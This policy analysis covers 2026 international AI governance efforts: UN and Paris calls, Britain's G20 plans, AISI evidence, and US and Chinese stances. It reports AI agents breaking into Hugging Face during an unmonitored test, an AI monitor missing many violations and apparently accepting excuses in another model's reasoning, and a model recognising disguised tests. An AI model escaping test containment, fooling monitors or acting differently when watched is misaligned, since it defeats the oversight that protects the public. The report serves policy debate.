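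The Council's members disagreed about whether such rules should be global. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, wanted to strengthen safeguards "without delay" and organise world governance of AI through the UN, with the companies taking part. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, called for "a consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump had told the General Assembly that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control".

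The United States can veto a resolution in the Security Council but not in the General Assembly, which could create a new body by majority vote, as it did with the scientific panel. Such a body could set standards without American consent, but it would struggle to verify anything because most of the companies it would need to inspect are in the United States.

Singapore suggested a more formal approach than the Call, which does not mention a treaty. On 27 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that members should explore "the idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards", following the UN's approach to climate change. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and leaves detailed duties to later agreements. This method can be slow. States adopted the climate convention in 1992 and were still negotiating over its central aims decades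 later.

### What has happened since the launch

Støre and Stubb held an online meeting on the Call on 28 October. The date is that of a post by Romania's foreign minister, reproduced in Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). Støre said afterwards that participants agreed governments could not ignore warnings about AI's risks. Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, citing the Norwegian government's website, reports that experts from interested countries will study how to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. Romania offered to share its experience in thematic groups.

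That is modest progress, since "explore" would normally involve work by experts. The subject may also be widening, as it did at the earlier AI summits. Romania's foreign ministry mentioned disinformation, cyber threats and military uses of AI as well as human control.

The Paris Call followed twelve days later. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Canada and Bahrain signed both it and the September text. Al Bayan adds that no official EU representative took part, although von der Leyen had signed in September. The Paris text is more concrete about testing. Signatories promised to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Governments also plan confidential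 channels for whistleblowers to report risks that a company prefers to keep quiet. The signatories went no further on the institution, promising only to study a mechanism for international cooperation.

EU leaders met in Ireland on 13 November for their first talks devoted entirely to AI. They aimed to agree on principles rather than take decisions, according to Calea Europeană's *Nicușor Dan, după primul summit în care liderii UE au discutat*. The September text leaves open who is responsible for an accident at the end of a chain of AI systems if no human controls each step, a question that Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, raised at the talks.

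### Is control slipping over the technology or the companies?

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, thinks the leaders have misidentified the problem. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, welcomed the wish to avert harm but said that society is losing control over the companies that make AI, not over the technology, cash.ch reports. A worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, and the companies could carry on in the meantime. He would rather the EU and the American government enforced existing European legislation and laws against hacking, and held developers liable. He expects the irresponsible behaviour would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

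The July intrusion is a good example for him, since OpenAI ran those tests without its usual monitoring. But laws against hacking usually require prosecutors to prove that a person intended the intrusion, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Fines and civil liability look more promising than prison, because courts can often impose them for carelessness.

His plan also depends on governments that hesitate to use the powers they have. According to The Indian Express' *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*, the EU has taken years to carry out its 2024 AI law, and some people already want it updated. After a meeting on 4 September, von der Leyen and her commissioners were still asking whether tougher rules would hurt the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow. She signed the Call less than three weeks later. Spielkamp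 could see this as proof that leaders appeal to the world to avoid acting at home, but a Commission that fears acting alone also has a sincere reason to want an agreement that binds the EU's competitors.

Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, gave the most direct reply to such criticism when NRK asked him what an appeal changes. He agreed the question was fair, but said governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means available, because a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier. That is a reasonable answer from Norway, which is home to none of those companies. It would be weaker coming from the European Commission, which enforces a law that already covers general-purpose models sold in the EU.

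### Are the requests practical enough?

Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed what leaders said that week about pacing and coordination but wanted "practical solutions". He listed four measures that every country should introduce immediately:

- licences that force companies to guarantee their systems are safe and controllable, before development as well as before release;
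- liability for companies, with criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm;
- a halt to developing the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement;
- exclusion from the market for companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

Licensing would give the word "mandatory" legal force, since a company without a licence could not lawfully proceed. Requiring a licence before development would also cover models that a company never intends to release. But an honest developer might be unable to give the required guarantee, because the UN panel had reported in July that science could not provide assurance against catastrophic harm. Strict licensing could then amount to a ban on frontier models. Aguirre might accept that result because he wants companies to build controllable tools instead, but the leaders, who began their text by praising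 AI's potential to strengthen their economies, probably would not.

Market exclusion is a better answer to Micaelsen's problem, because a country with no AI companies can still decide what businesses may sell there. A small country has little leverage alone, but the signatories include Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia and the European Commission, and developers would not want to lose their combined customers. The signatories could set a common condition for market entry, such as independent evaluation, without waiting for the UN or the United States.

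The institute regards recursive self-improvement as the most urgent matter. Its director of policy, Mark Brakel, responded to the Call on 28 September and demanded, in the title of his statement, that companies immediately limit the practice. The limit would first have to be defined, because AI models already write much of the code at some companies. It would also be hard to enforce through the market, because a company can use its models for research internally without selling anything. To check compliance, governments would need the kind of verification that the September signatories only asked UN members to explore.

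## What does Britain want the G20 to agree?

Britain wants the G20, a forum of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the leaders' summit that Britain will host in November 2027. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, set out this aim on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, the group of MPs who chair the House of Commons' specialist committees. He proposed four principles, or guardrails, as the start of a negotiation. He did not announce a law applying them to AI developers in Britain.

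### The tipping point

Burnham used "tipping point" in two senses. At the hearing he said AI was already at the point where it could become a technology that does significant harm, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The Prime Minister's Office defined the phrase more narrowly, as a moment when AI can improve itself without human direction and people can neither fully understand the process nor guarantee control of it. His office wrote that the world could be approaching that moment, but Burnham stated without qualification in the same announcement that the world is approaching it.

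Burnham had telephoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November. He asked what they were seeing in their own research, how much the pace of progress worried them, and what governments should do. He planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI in the days after. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript of the exchange on AI, in which Burnham says some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. He did not name them or explain what kind of intervention they wanted.

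### What the AI Security Institute told him

Burnham's other main source was a four-page letter signed by AISI's directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). His office published it that afternoon at his request. The directors "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that on the present course AI's capabilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control them. They were firmer about existing safety techniques, writing that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate" for much more capable systems.

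The widely reported statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" may not come from the letter. The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, attributes it to the letter, but in Byrne's transcript Burnham says it in his own words after he has finished quoting. The passage he had just read out says it is "highly uncertain" how far the automation of AI research will go.

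ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post, summarises much of the letter's evidence. At OpenAI, each researcher directs on average almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year. The agents complete nearly half of these research tasks, which take several hours each, without human help. METR estimates from internal company data that models are improving about twice as fast as a result. The letter also reports, according to Inc. Russia, a business news site, that AI plays a substantial part in more than 90% of Anthropic's research work, although the company has not yet seen a fully autonomous process for developing a new model.

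Hours of agent work don't measure how useful the work is, because an agent can spend a whole day on an idea that fails. METR's estimate is more relevant to the pace of progress, but it also depends on data that the companies supplied.

The letter's evidence on oversight is more troubling. About 30,000 agents work simultaneously on Anthropic's internal platform, according to ai-monitor. An automated system flags roughly 100,000 records of their activity, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. This could be adequate if the automated checks were very reliable. In a test of GPT-6.2 Astra, a new OpenAI model, it missed 19% of the known violations in another model's behaviour, and 51% when it could also read that model's written reasoning. The extra information should have helped, but the checking model may have accepted excuses in the reasoning. The test does not measure how well Anthropic's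 system works, because it involved an OpenAI model, but it shows that one AI system can be a poor check on another.

GPT-6.2 Astra also identified 85% of AISI's test runs as tests, even though the testers had tried to disguise them. A model that can tell tests from real use might behave well only in tests, so good results are weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

According to Inc. Russia, the institute says progress might slow because of shortages of computing power and new training data, and because models have difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. But the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the same day as the letter, says even partial automation matters because faster research could bring dangerous cyber and biological capabilities before people can measure them and test safeguards.

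AISI's tone had changed within a year. In December 2025 it wrote only that "some of the capabilities" a model would need to evade human control were improving, according to a House of Lords Library briefing. The briefing adds that experts disagreed about when, if ever, loss of control would become a significant risk.

Burnham had also seen new evidence about cyberattacks before he spoke. AISI had expected its most advanced cyber test to remain useful for months, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 of computing, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter safeguards. Those safeguards should hinder an ordinary user, but they matter less if the model acts outside its instructions or someone steals its files.

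### What the four guardrails would require

Burnham did not translate his guardrails into legal duties. The table shows what each would most naturally require.

| Guardrail | Developer | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Monitor systems, including those in internal use, and be able to interrupt them | Define adequate control and decide who can order a stop |
| Transparency | Disclose known risks and report incidents quickly | Define a reportable incident, set a deadline and staff an office to receive reports |
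| Independent verification | Give outside experts access to models, records and staff | Find qualified experts and secure their access |
| AI for good | Keep dangerous abilities and model files from malicious users | Decide who may use the most dangerous abilities, and on what terms |

At the hearing, Burnham called for control "at every level", which could include the training and internal use of models, where the Hugging Face intrusion began. The written version from his office omits "at every level" and says that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". LBC's summary changes the meaning, saying that users can tell the AI when it has gone wrong, which they can already do. Burnham was asking for people to detect a fault and intervene, and AISI's evidence suggests that detection is becoming harder.

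It is also unclear who would "step in". An engineer might shut down a faulty agent, which is human direction of a running system, or a minister might halt a company's training run, which is public authority over companies. A government could accept either of these and reject the other.

The second guardrail, like the September Call's request on incidents, depends on what counts as an incident. Governments would learn most from a rule that also covered near misses, such as agents reaching the internet during a test. They would also need staff who could recognise the important reports, because developers would send in many trivial ones.

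On independent verification, Burnham told MPs that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", a detail his office left out of its written version. Unlike someone who receives a finished model a week before release, an embedded evaluator can watch a model during training and see how staff respond to a warning. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised in September to admit such evaluators, but access does not guarantee that evaluators can publish what they find. Liam Byrne, who questioned Burnham, said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham did not respond directly to this point. A stronger guardrail would specify what a company may redact and who can challenge its decision.

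Under the last guardrail, Burnham wants AI to serve science and medicine, and he wants developers to concentrate powerful models in the hands of good actors. That restriction is hard to combine with open-weight release. According to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Tom Ough suggested in *UnHerd* that Britain could narrow the gap with the United States and China by building on open-weight models and greatly expanding its data centres. If Britain did so, it would have to decide which models are too dangerous to release with open weights.

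### From Miami to Manchester

Britain plans to start within weeks, when AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards ahead of the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026. The United States will hand the G20 presidency to Britain at that meeting. Inc. Russia reports that the draft standards will be voluntary and will cover the monitoring of frontier models, openness about automated research, and risk management. Negotiations would continue through 2027, and IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the Manchester summit to 27–28 November. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait until then to act.

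Standards may be the most useful part of this plan because they do not need unanimous support. A company can adopt a good monitoring standard as soon as it is published, and a national regulator can later make it compulsory. A compact could give such standards political backing, but it would only be a declaration unless its members made it binding.

The G20 has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or formal voting. Its members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. The country holding the presidency proposes the agenda and chairs the talks. The leaders' representatives, known as sherpas, negotiate a text until no member objects. Britain can therefore put AI first on the agenda and write the first draft, but the United States, China or Russia could each hold up a sentence it disliked. Trump has already dismissed the need for international guardrails.

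Because the G20 works by consensus, it tends to agree on wording that members can interpret differently. The United States, China and Russia all endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, which committed them to nothing. They could probably accept "AI for good" as easily, and perhaps a general statement that humans should remain in control. Independent verification would be much harder to accept, because it could mean letting foreign experts into American and Chinese laboratories, where both governments have commercial and military secrets to protect. Russia has less frontier AI to protect, but it could still withhold consent to gain something on another subject.

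The G20's record gives some grounds for hope. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) describes an analysis of 71 official documents from 2016 to 2024, which found no language of competition, race or rivalry in passages on AI governance. Turobov takes this as evidence that the G20 has kept cooperation on AI apart from other disputes. But all members must approve a text and would be unlikely to call one another rivals in it, so the absence of such language may have more to do with how they write than how they behave. The best-known result of those years, the AI Principles of 2019, was non-binding and came largely from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

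G20 leaders have sometimes issued declarations despite a member's disagreement. At Hamburg in 2017, they noted the American decision to leave the Paris climate agreement, and the other members called the agreement irreversible. In 2025, the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit, where leaders adopted a declaration over its objections. Britain could use either method in Manchester, but the resulting text would lack the support of the government with the most direct authority over OpenAI and Anthropic.

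A coalition smaller than the G20 could agree on more. Five G20 countries (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye) signed the September Call for Control at its launch, as did the president of the European Commission. With Britain, they could share test results, exchange incident reports and require an independent evaluation before a company sells them a frontier model. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which would help those without their own testers. But the coalition would have no right to enter a laboratory in California and little influence over models that companies use only internally.

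Smaller groups can also lose interest. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, pioneered a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, and leading companies agreed to report on how they follow it. By the G7's 2025 summit in Canada, leaders were mostly discussing AI's economic benefits, as Shamir and Khullar (2025) point out in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*. Britain holds the G20 presidency for one year, so any coalition it assembles would need work that continues after the next host takes over.

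### What Britain has done at home

Burnham has raised the standing of AI within government. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on its opportunities and risks, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, now attends Cabinet. Burnham told MPs that others "had to" persuade him to make that appointment and that he was now extremely relieved he had. A committee led by the prime minister can settle disputes between departments, but it does not give the government any new power over companies.

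The Budget also provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The announcement did not break down the £500 million, so the share for testing could be small. AISI is still well funded by international standards. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report, puts the American equivalent's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's.

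Cyber defence had become urgent the week before the hearing, when an attack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Burnham said the speed and nature of the activity indicated that the attackers had used AI tools, although investigators had not identified them. He said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, but did not give the figures.

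The government's response is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres, and make organisations report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers have promised only to review whether the rules should also cover government services, such as the ones that had just gone offline. The bill deals mainly with the possible victims of an attack, such as hospitals, and would not require the developer of an AI model that carried out an attack to report it.

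Labour's 2024 election manifesto had promised more, pledging "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After more than a year without a bill, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) blamed "competing priorities" for the delay. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* urged a Burnham government to keep the promise, arguing that AI systems had since become powerful enough to justify it. The government's AI update of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Burnham's announcements on 30 November did not include either.

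Without such a law, AISI depends on companies' goodwill. In early September, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might withhold their next models from AISI, but OpenAI later let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before release. AISI may get good access in practice, but a company can end that access when a test becomes inconvenient.

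The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs chaired by Byrne, had examined these weaknesses twelve days before the hearing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards:

- no definition of the harms and of acceptable risk;
- no statutory power to gain access to models;
- no independent verification of companies' safety claims;
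- no controls on training and internal use, or enforceable containment;
- no required safety evidence before release;
- no mandatory incident reporting;
- no power to stop a dangerous system;
- weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse;
- unclear liability and redress;
- too little protection for whistleblowers.

Burnham's guardrails address some of these gaps in principle, most clearly verification and incident reporting. They do not mention liability or whistleblowers, or define the power to stop a system. Parliament could close most of the gaps without waiting for the G20, for example by requiring any company that sells a frontier model in Britain to give AISI access to it first.

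Britain has reasons to work internationally. The Cabinet Office argued in September that no country can tackle these risks alone. Most leading developers are based abroad, and a company that disliked a British law might delay its products in Britain or cooperate less with AISI. But a domestic law would help Britain in the negotiations. Burnham is asking other governments to support transparency and independent checks, and any of them could ask why Britain has not made both compulsory for companies operating on its territory.

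### How people responded

Byrne told Burnham that the guardrails were "really good to hear" and echoed much of his committee's report, then pressed him on whether companies would accept them. Other MPs had already asked for more. In September, Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence, AI that surpasses human abilities, but said he did not want to ban innovation. Another letter from that month, published by UK Parliament, asked whether ministers still thought companies' voluntary commitments were enough after the Hugging Face incident or were considering new legal requirements.

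The *Financial Times* wrote that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" for Burnham when he took office, according to *The Week*. Ough thought Burnham might deserve credit for changing his mind, but that taking so long reflected poorly on him. In *The Guardian*, Robert Booth focused more on the role Burnham might play abroad, as a broker between larger powers.

On the day of the hearing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, the Associated Press reported. Earlier in November, he published a second part of his essay on pacing the frontier, which proposed principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development. The measures on pace go further than anything in Burnham's guardrails.

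Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, told the BBC that he expected many hacking incidents in 2027, some of them extremely severe. If he is right, they would happen while the G20 is still negotiating.

Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, said in IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that labs are unlikely to open themselves to inspection voluntarily. He wanted Britain to use the power it already has and consider "making transparency a condition of operating here". This would affect companies that want British customers or staff. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would find it especially hard to avoid.

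## Where do the United States and China stand?

An agreement on frontier AI would achieve little without the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable models. Most leading developers are American, so American law covers more frontier research than any other country's. Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Xiaomi publish many of the strongest open-weight models. The US government decides which advanced chips American companies may sell to China, which gives it some influence over how fast Chinese firms progress.

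Neither government signed the September Call for Control at its launch. President Donald Trump opposes international regulation of AI and wants the United States to stay ahead. President Xi Jinping says AI must always remain under human control, and his diplomats ask for a global framework. The two governments differ less in practice, because Trump has agreed to talks with Xi about AI's dangers, and China's binding rules mostly cover services offered to the public and the content they generate.

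### "Strong and smart"

By 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace, Trump had rejected new guardrails. Axios quoted him as saying the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. He has also repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

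If an elected president watched over AI companies, that would be a form of public authority over them. But he could act on a danger only if somebody found it and told him in time, and Trump did not say who would do that.

In late September he also ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence". According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, although officials had 60 days to develop a possible new definition. The term is easy to confuse with "superintelligence" as researchers already use it, which means only AI beyond human ability, the kind Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban.

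Trump sounded a little more cautious at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, where he called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements". He opposed "any form of globalist regulation" according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) and ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, but IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, has "robust regulation". The difference matters because he could object to "globalist" rules and still accept strict American ones. All three reports agree that he also opposed "anything to control" the technology, a position very far from the wording of the September Call.

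After the summit he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He did not name a rule he would accept.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the testing centre

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer who has led the Securities and Exchange Commission and has no background in technology, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office.

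The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government. Counting from the announcement, the deadline would be around the start of February 2027. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* says its members will review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and suggest ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". Clayton's group could improve incident reporting under those authorities, but the phrase suggests Trump does not expect it to ask Congress for new powers.

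The US government already has a body for testing AI models. President Joe Biden's administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found its main work largely unchanged. But Lutnick told the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Its staff must therefore look for dangers in American models while also defending those models against foreign regulators, who could cite any danger the staff publish.

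After Trump's change of vocabulary, the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that, as of early November, the centre still receives only $10 million a year. Its director lost his job within days of being hired in April, his replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of its parent institute now fills in. The centre has stopped publishing its findings on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress asked why.

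Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently become involved in the centre's work and that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials might soften the findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but outsiders will struggle to tell while the centre publishes nothing.

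Methods for testing AI agents are still immature, so more money would not solve every problem. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Testers used to check only whether the booking was correct, so they could miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Likewise, nobody could have learned of the agents' break-in at Hugging Face by looking only at their answers.

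Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, objects to Trump's choice of an intelligence chief and a Pentagon official. He says Trump is treating AI safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of privacy and consumer protection. His objection is slightly weaker because the FTC chairman, whose agency protects consumers, is also on the Force. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The investigation relies on existing law, as the administration prefers.

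### The argument from competition

Clayton made the administration's case most clearly in the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by AFP. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, because being second would increase the dangers from America's adversaries, while being first would help the government deal with them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied this argument to cyberattacks, telling CNBC that Chinese models were dangerous and that the best defence was for American labs "to continue at the frontier". By this reasoning, regulation that slowed those labs would let Chinese firms catch up, and Americans would lose that defence.

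The argument is reasonable for attacks by a rival state or by criminals, since a company with a stronger model can find software flaws before an attacker with a weaker one. It is much less convincing for loss of control. Bessent said that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, but OpenAI had admitted in July that its own agents attacked Hugging Face. America's lead did not prevent that attack, and the agents were dangerous partly because they were capable.

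Trump has also answered calls for regulation by saying that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI, according to AFP. This does not cover AI systems that act on their own.

The size of the American lead also matters, because the case against delay is strongest when the race is close. Trump says the United States is leading "by a lot", and Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making chips. If they are right, American companies could spend several more weeks testing each model without falling behind. Officials could reply that a lead in chips does not guarantee a lead in models, or that a series of short delays would add up. They would then have to explain how much delay would put the lead at risk, which Clayton's group could usefully estimate.

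### Dissent in Congress

Some members of Congress want much more control over AI than the administration does. The bill Sanders proposed with Representative Greg Casar would set penalties comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly introduced two narrower bills in June to preserve human judgement and accountability in military AI, but Frudd reported on 22 November that neither had passed. Concern also extends to the right, where Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September into OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack.

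Public opinion gives these politicians some support. In a poll cited by Tom's Hardware, 79% of Americans considered AI safety more important than having frontier models. Trump's party also lost ground in the November midterm elections, although voters had many other reasons for their choice. To pass a law, even a sympathetic Congress would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

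Trump has meanwhile relied on a voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September.

### What does China mean by "controllable"?

Xi Jinping made human control a theme of Chinese diplomacy in October 2023, when he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative calls on developers to keep AI under human control at all times and to build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. It supports an international AI institution within the UN framework and opposes countries forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI, an objection that would apply to American chip restrictions. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China must make AI safe, reliable and controllable.

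The usual Chinese phrase is *anquan kekong*. *Anquan* means both "safe" and "secure", so it loses the distinction English speakers draw between an AI that causes accidents and one that an enemy exploits. *Kekong* means "controllable", but Chinese officials have applied the idea of control to several different things.

| What people are to control | Chinese text | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system | Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Human control at all times; systems that others can monitor and trace |
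| The provider | Interim Measures for generative AI services, 2023 | Security assessments and registration of algorithms for services that can influence public opinion |
| The content | The same Interim Measures | Output that upholds "core socialist values" and does not undermine the state |
| The supply of technology | National Security Law, 2015 | Core technologies and critical infrastructure that are "secure and controllable" |

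When Xi speaks to foreign leaders about controlling AI, he means controlling the system itself, but China's binding domestic rules deal mainly with the provider and the content. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public is responsible for what the chatbot produces, and officials can order the company to correct or suspend the service. The newest rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, follow this pattern for AI services that imitate human companions. The *South China Morning Post* reported beforehand that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised humanlike agents.

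Avoiding forbidden political subjects does not necessarily make a model easier to stop. A chatbot could pass every content check and still, when working as an agent, enter computers that are off limits. The 2023 measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The measures would therefore not cover a Chinese lab whose agents broke out of an internal test, as OpenAI's did, though cybersecurity laws might.

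Chinese experts take loss of control seriously. A national standards committee included it in the AI Safety Governance Framework and gave it more prominence in a revised edition in September 2025, but companies have no legal duty to follow the framework. Unlike the US federal government, China has officials who are used to examining models before release and can keep a company off the market. They could add tests of whether a model evades human oversight to the checks they already run. However, the system serves the Communist Party's authority, and Chinese citizens cannot change how officials use it through elections.

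China has talked about controlling AI while offering other countries access to it. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Twelve days later, China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed at the previous year's conference, with Shanghai as its likely home. Li presented it as a way to coordinate rules and keep AI from becoming exclusive to a few countries and companies.

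The organisation could become a place to agree on tests and thresholds, but its founder has a strong interest in spreading Chinese technology, and American companies seem unlikely to accept its inspectors. Xi's own priorities were mixed in November. In his APEC speech, he called AI and the digital economy "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged wider adoption, IANS reports. He spoke to Trump about human control of AI the same day.

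### One dialogue with two names

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and Biden's meeting with Xi that November produced the statement on nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* saw the new channels for dialogue announced at the summit as promising but uncertain.

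The talks then became part of a wider negotiation. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed AI in September during consultations on economic and trade issues. Bessent, who leads the American side on trade, also became the main American voice on the AI dialogue. His access to Trump helps him get decisions, but because he handles AI safety together with tariffs and chips, either government could be tempted to make concessions on one in exchange for gains on another.

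Trump received Xi in Washington on 24 September. The next day, the White House announced that the two governments would set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese statement of 26 September called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", though Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the new term.

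In American usage, "SI" means AI, so the two names do not by themselves suggest a dispute about substance. But officials setting up an incident channel will need to agree on what counts as an incident, which is harder than agreeing on a name, and neither government has published a definition.

Trump soon cast doubt on the agreement, saying on 29 September that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews. But in a November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent said the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that he said the governments were still establishing the incident channel, almost seven weeks after the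 White House announced it.

### Did the November exchange take place?

Before leaving for China, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI always to remain under human control. The Chinese account of the meeting includes a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

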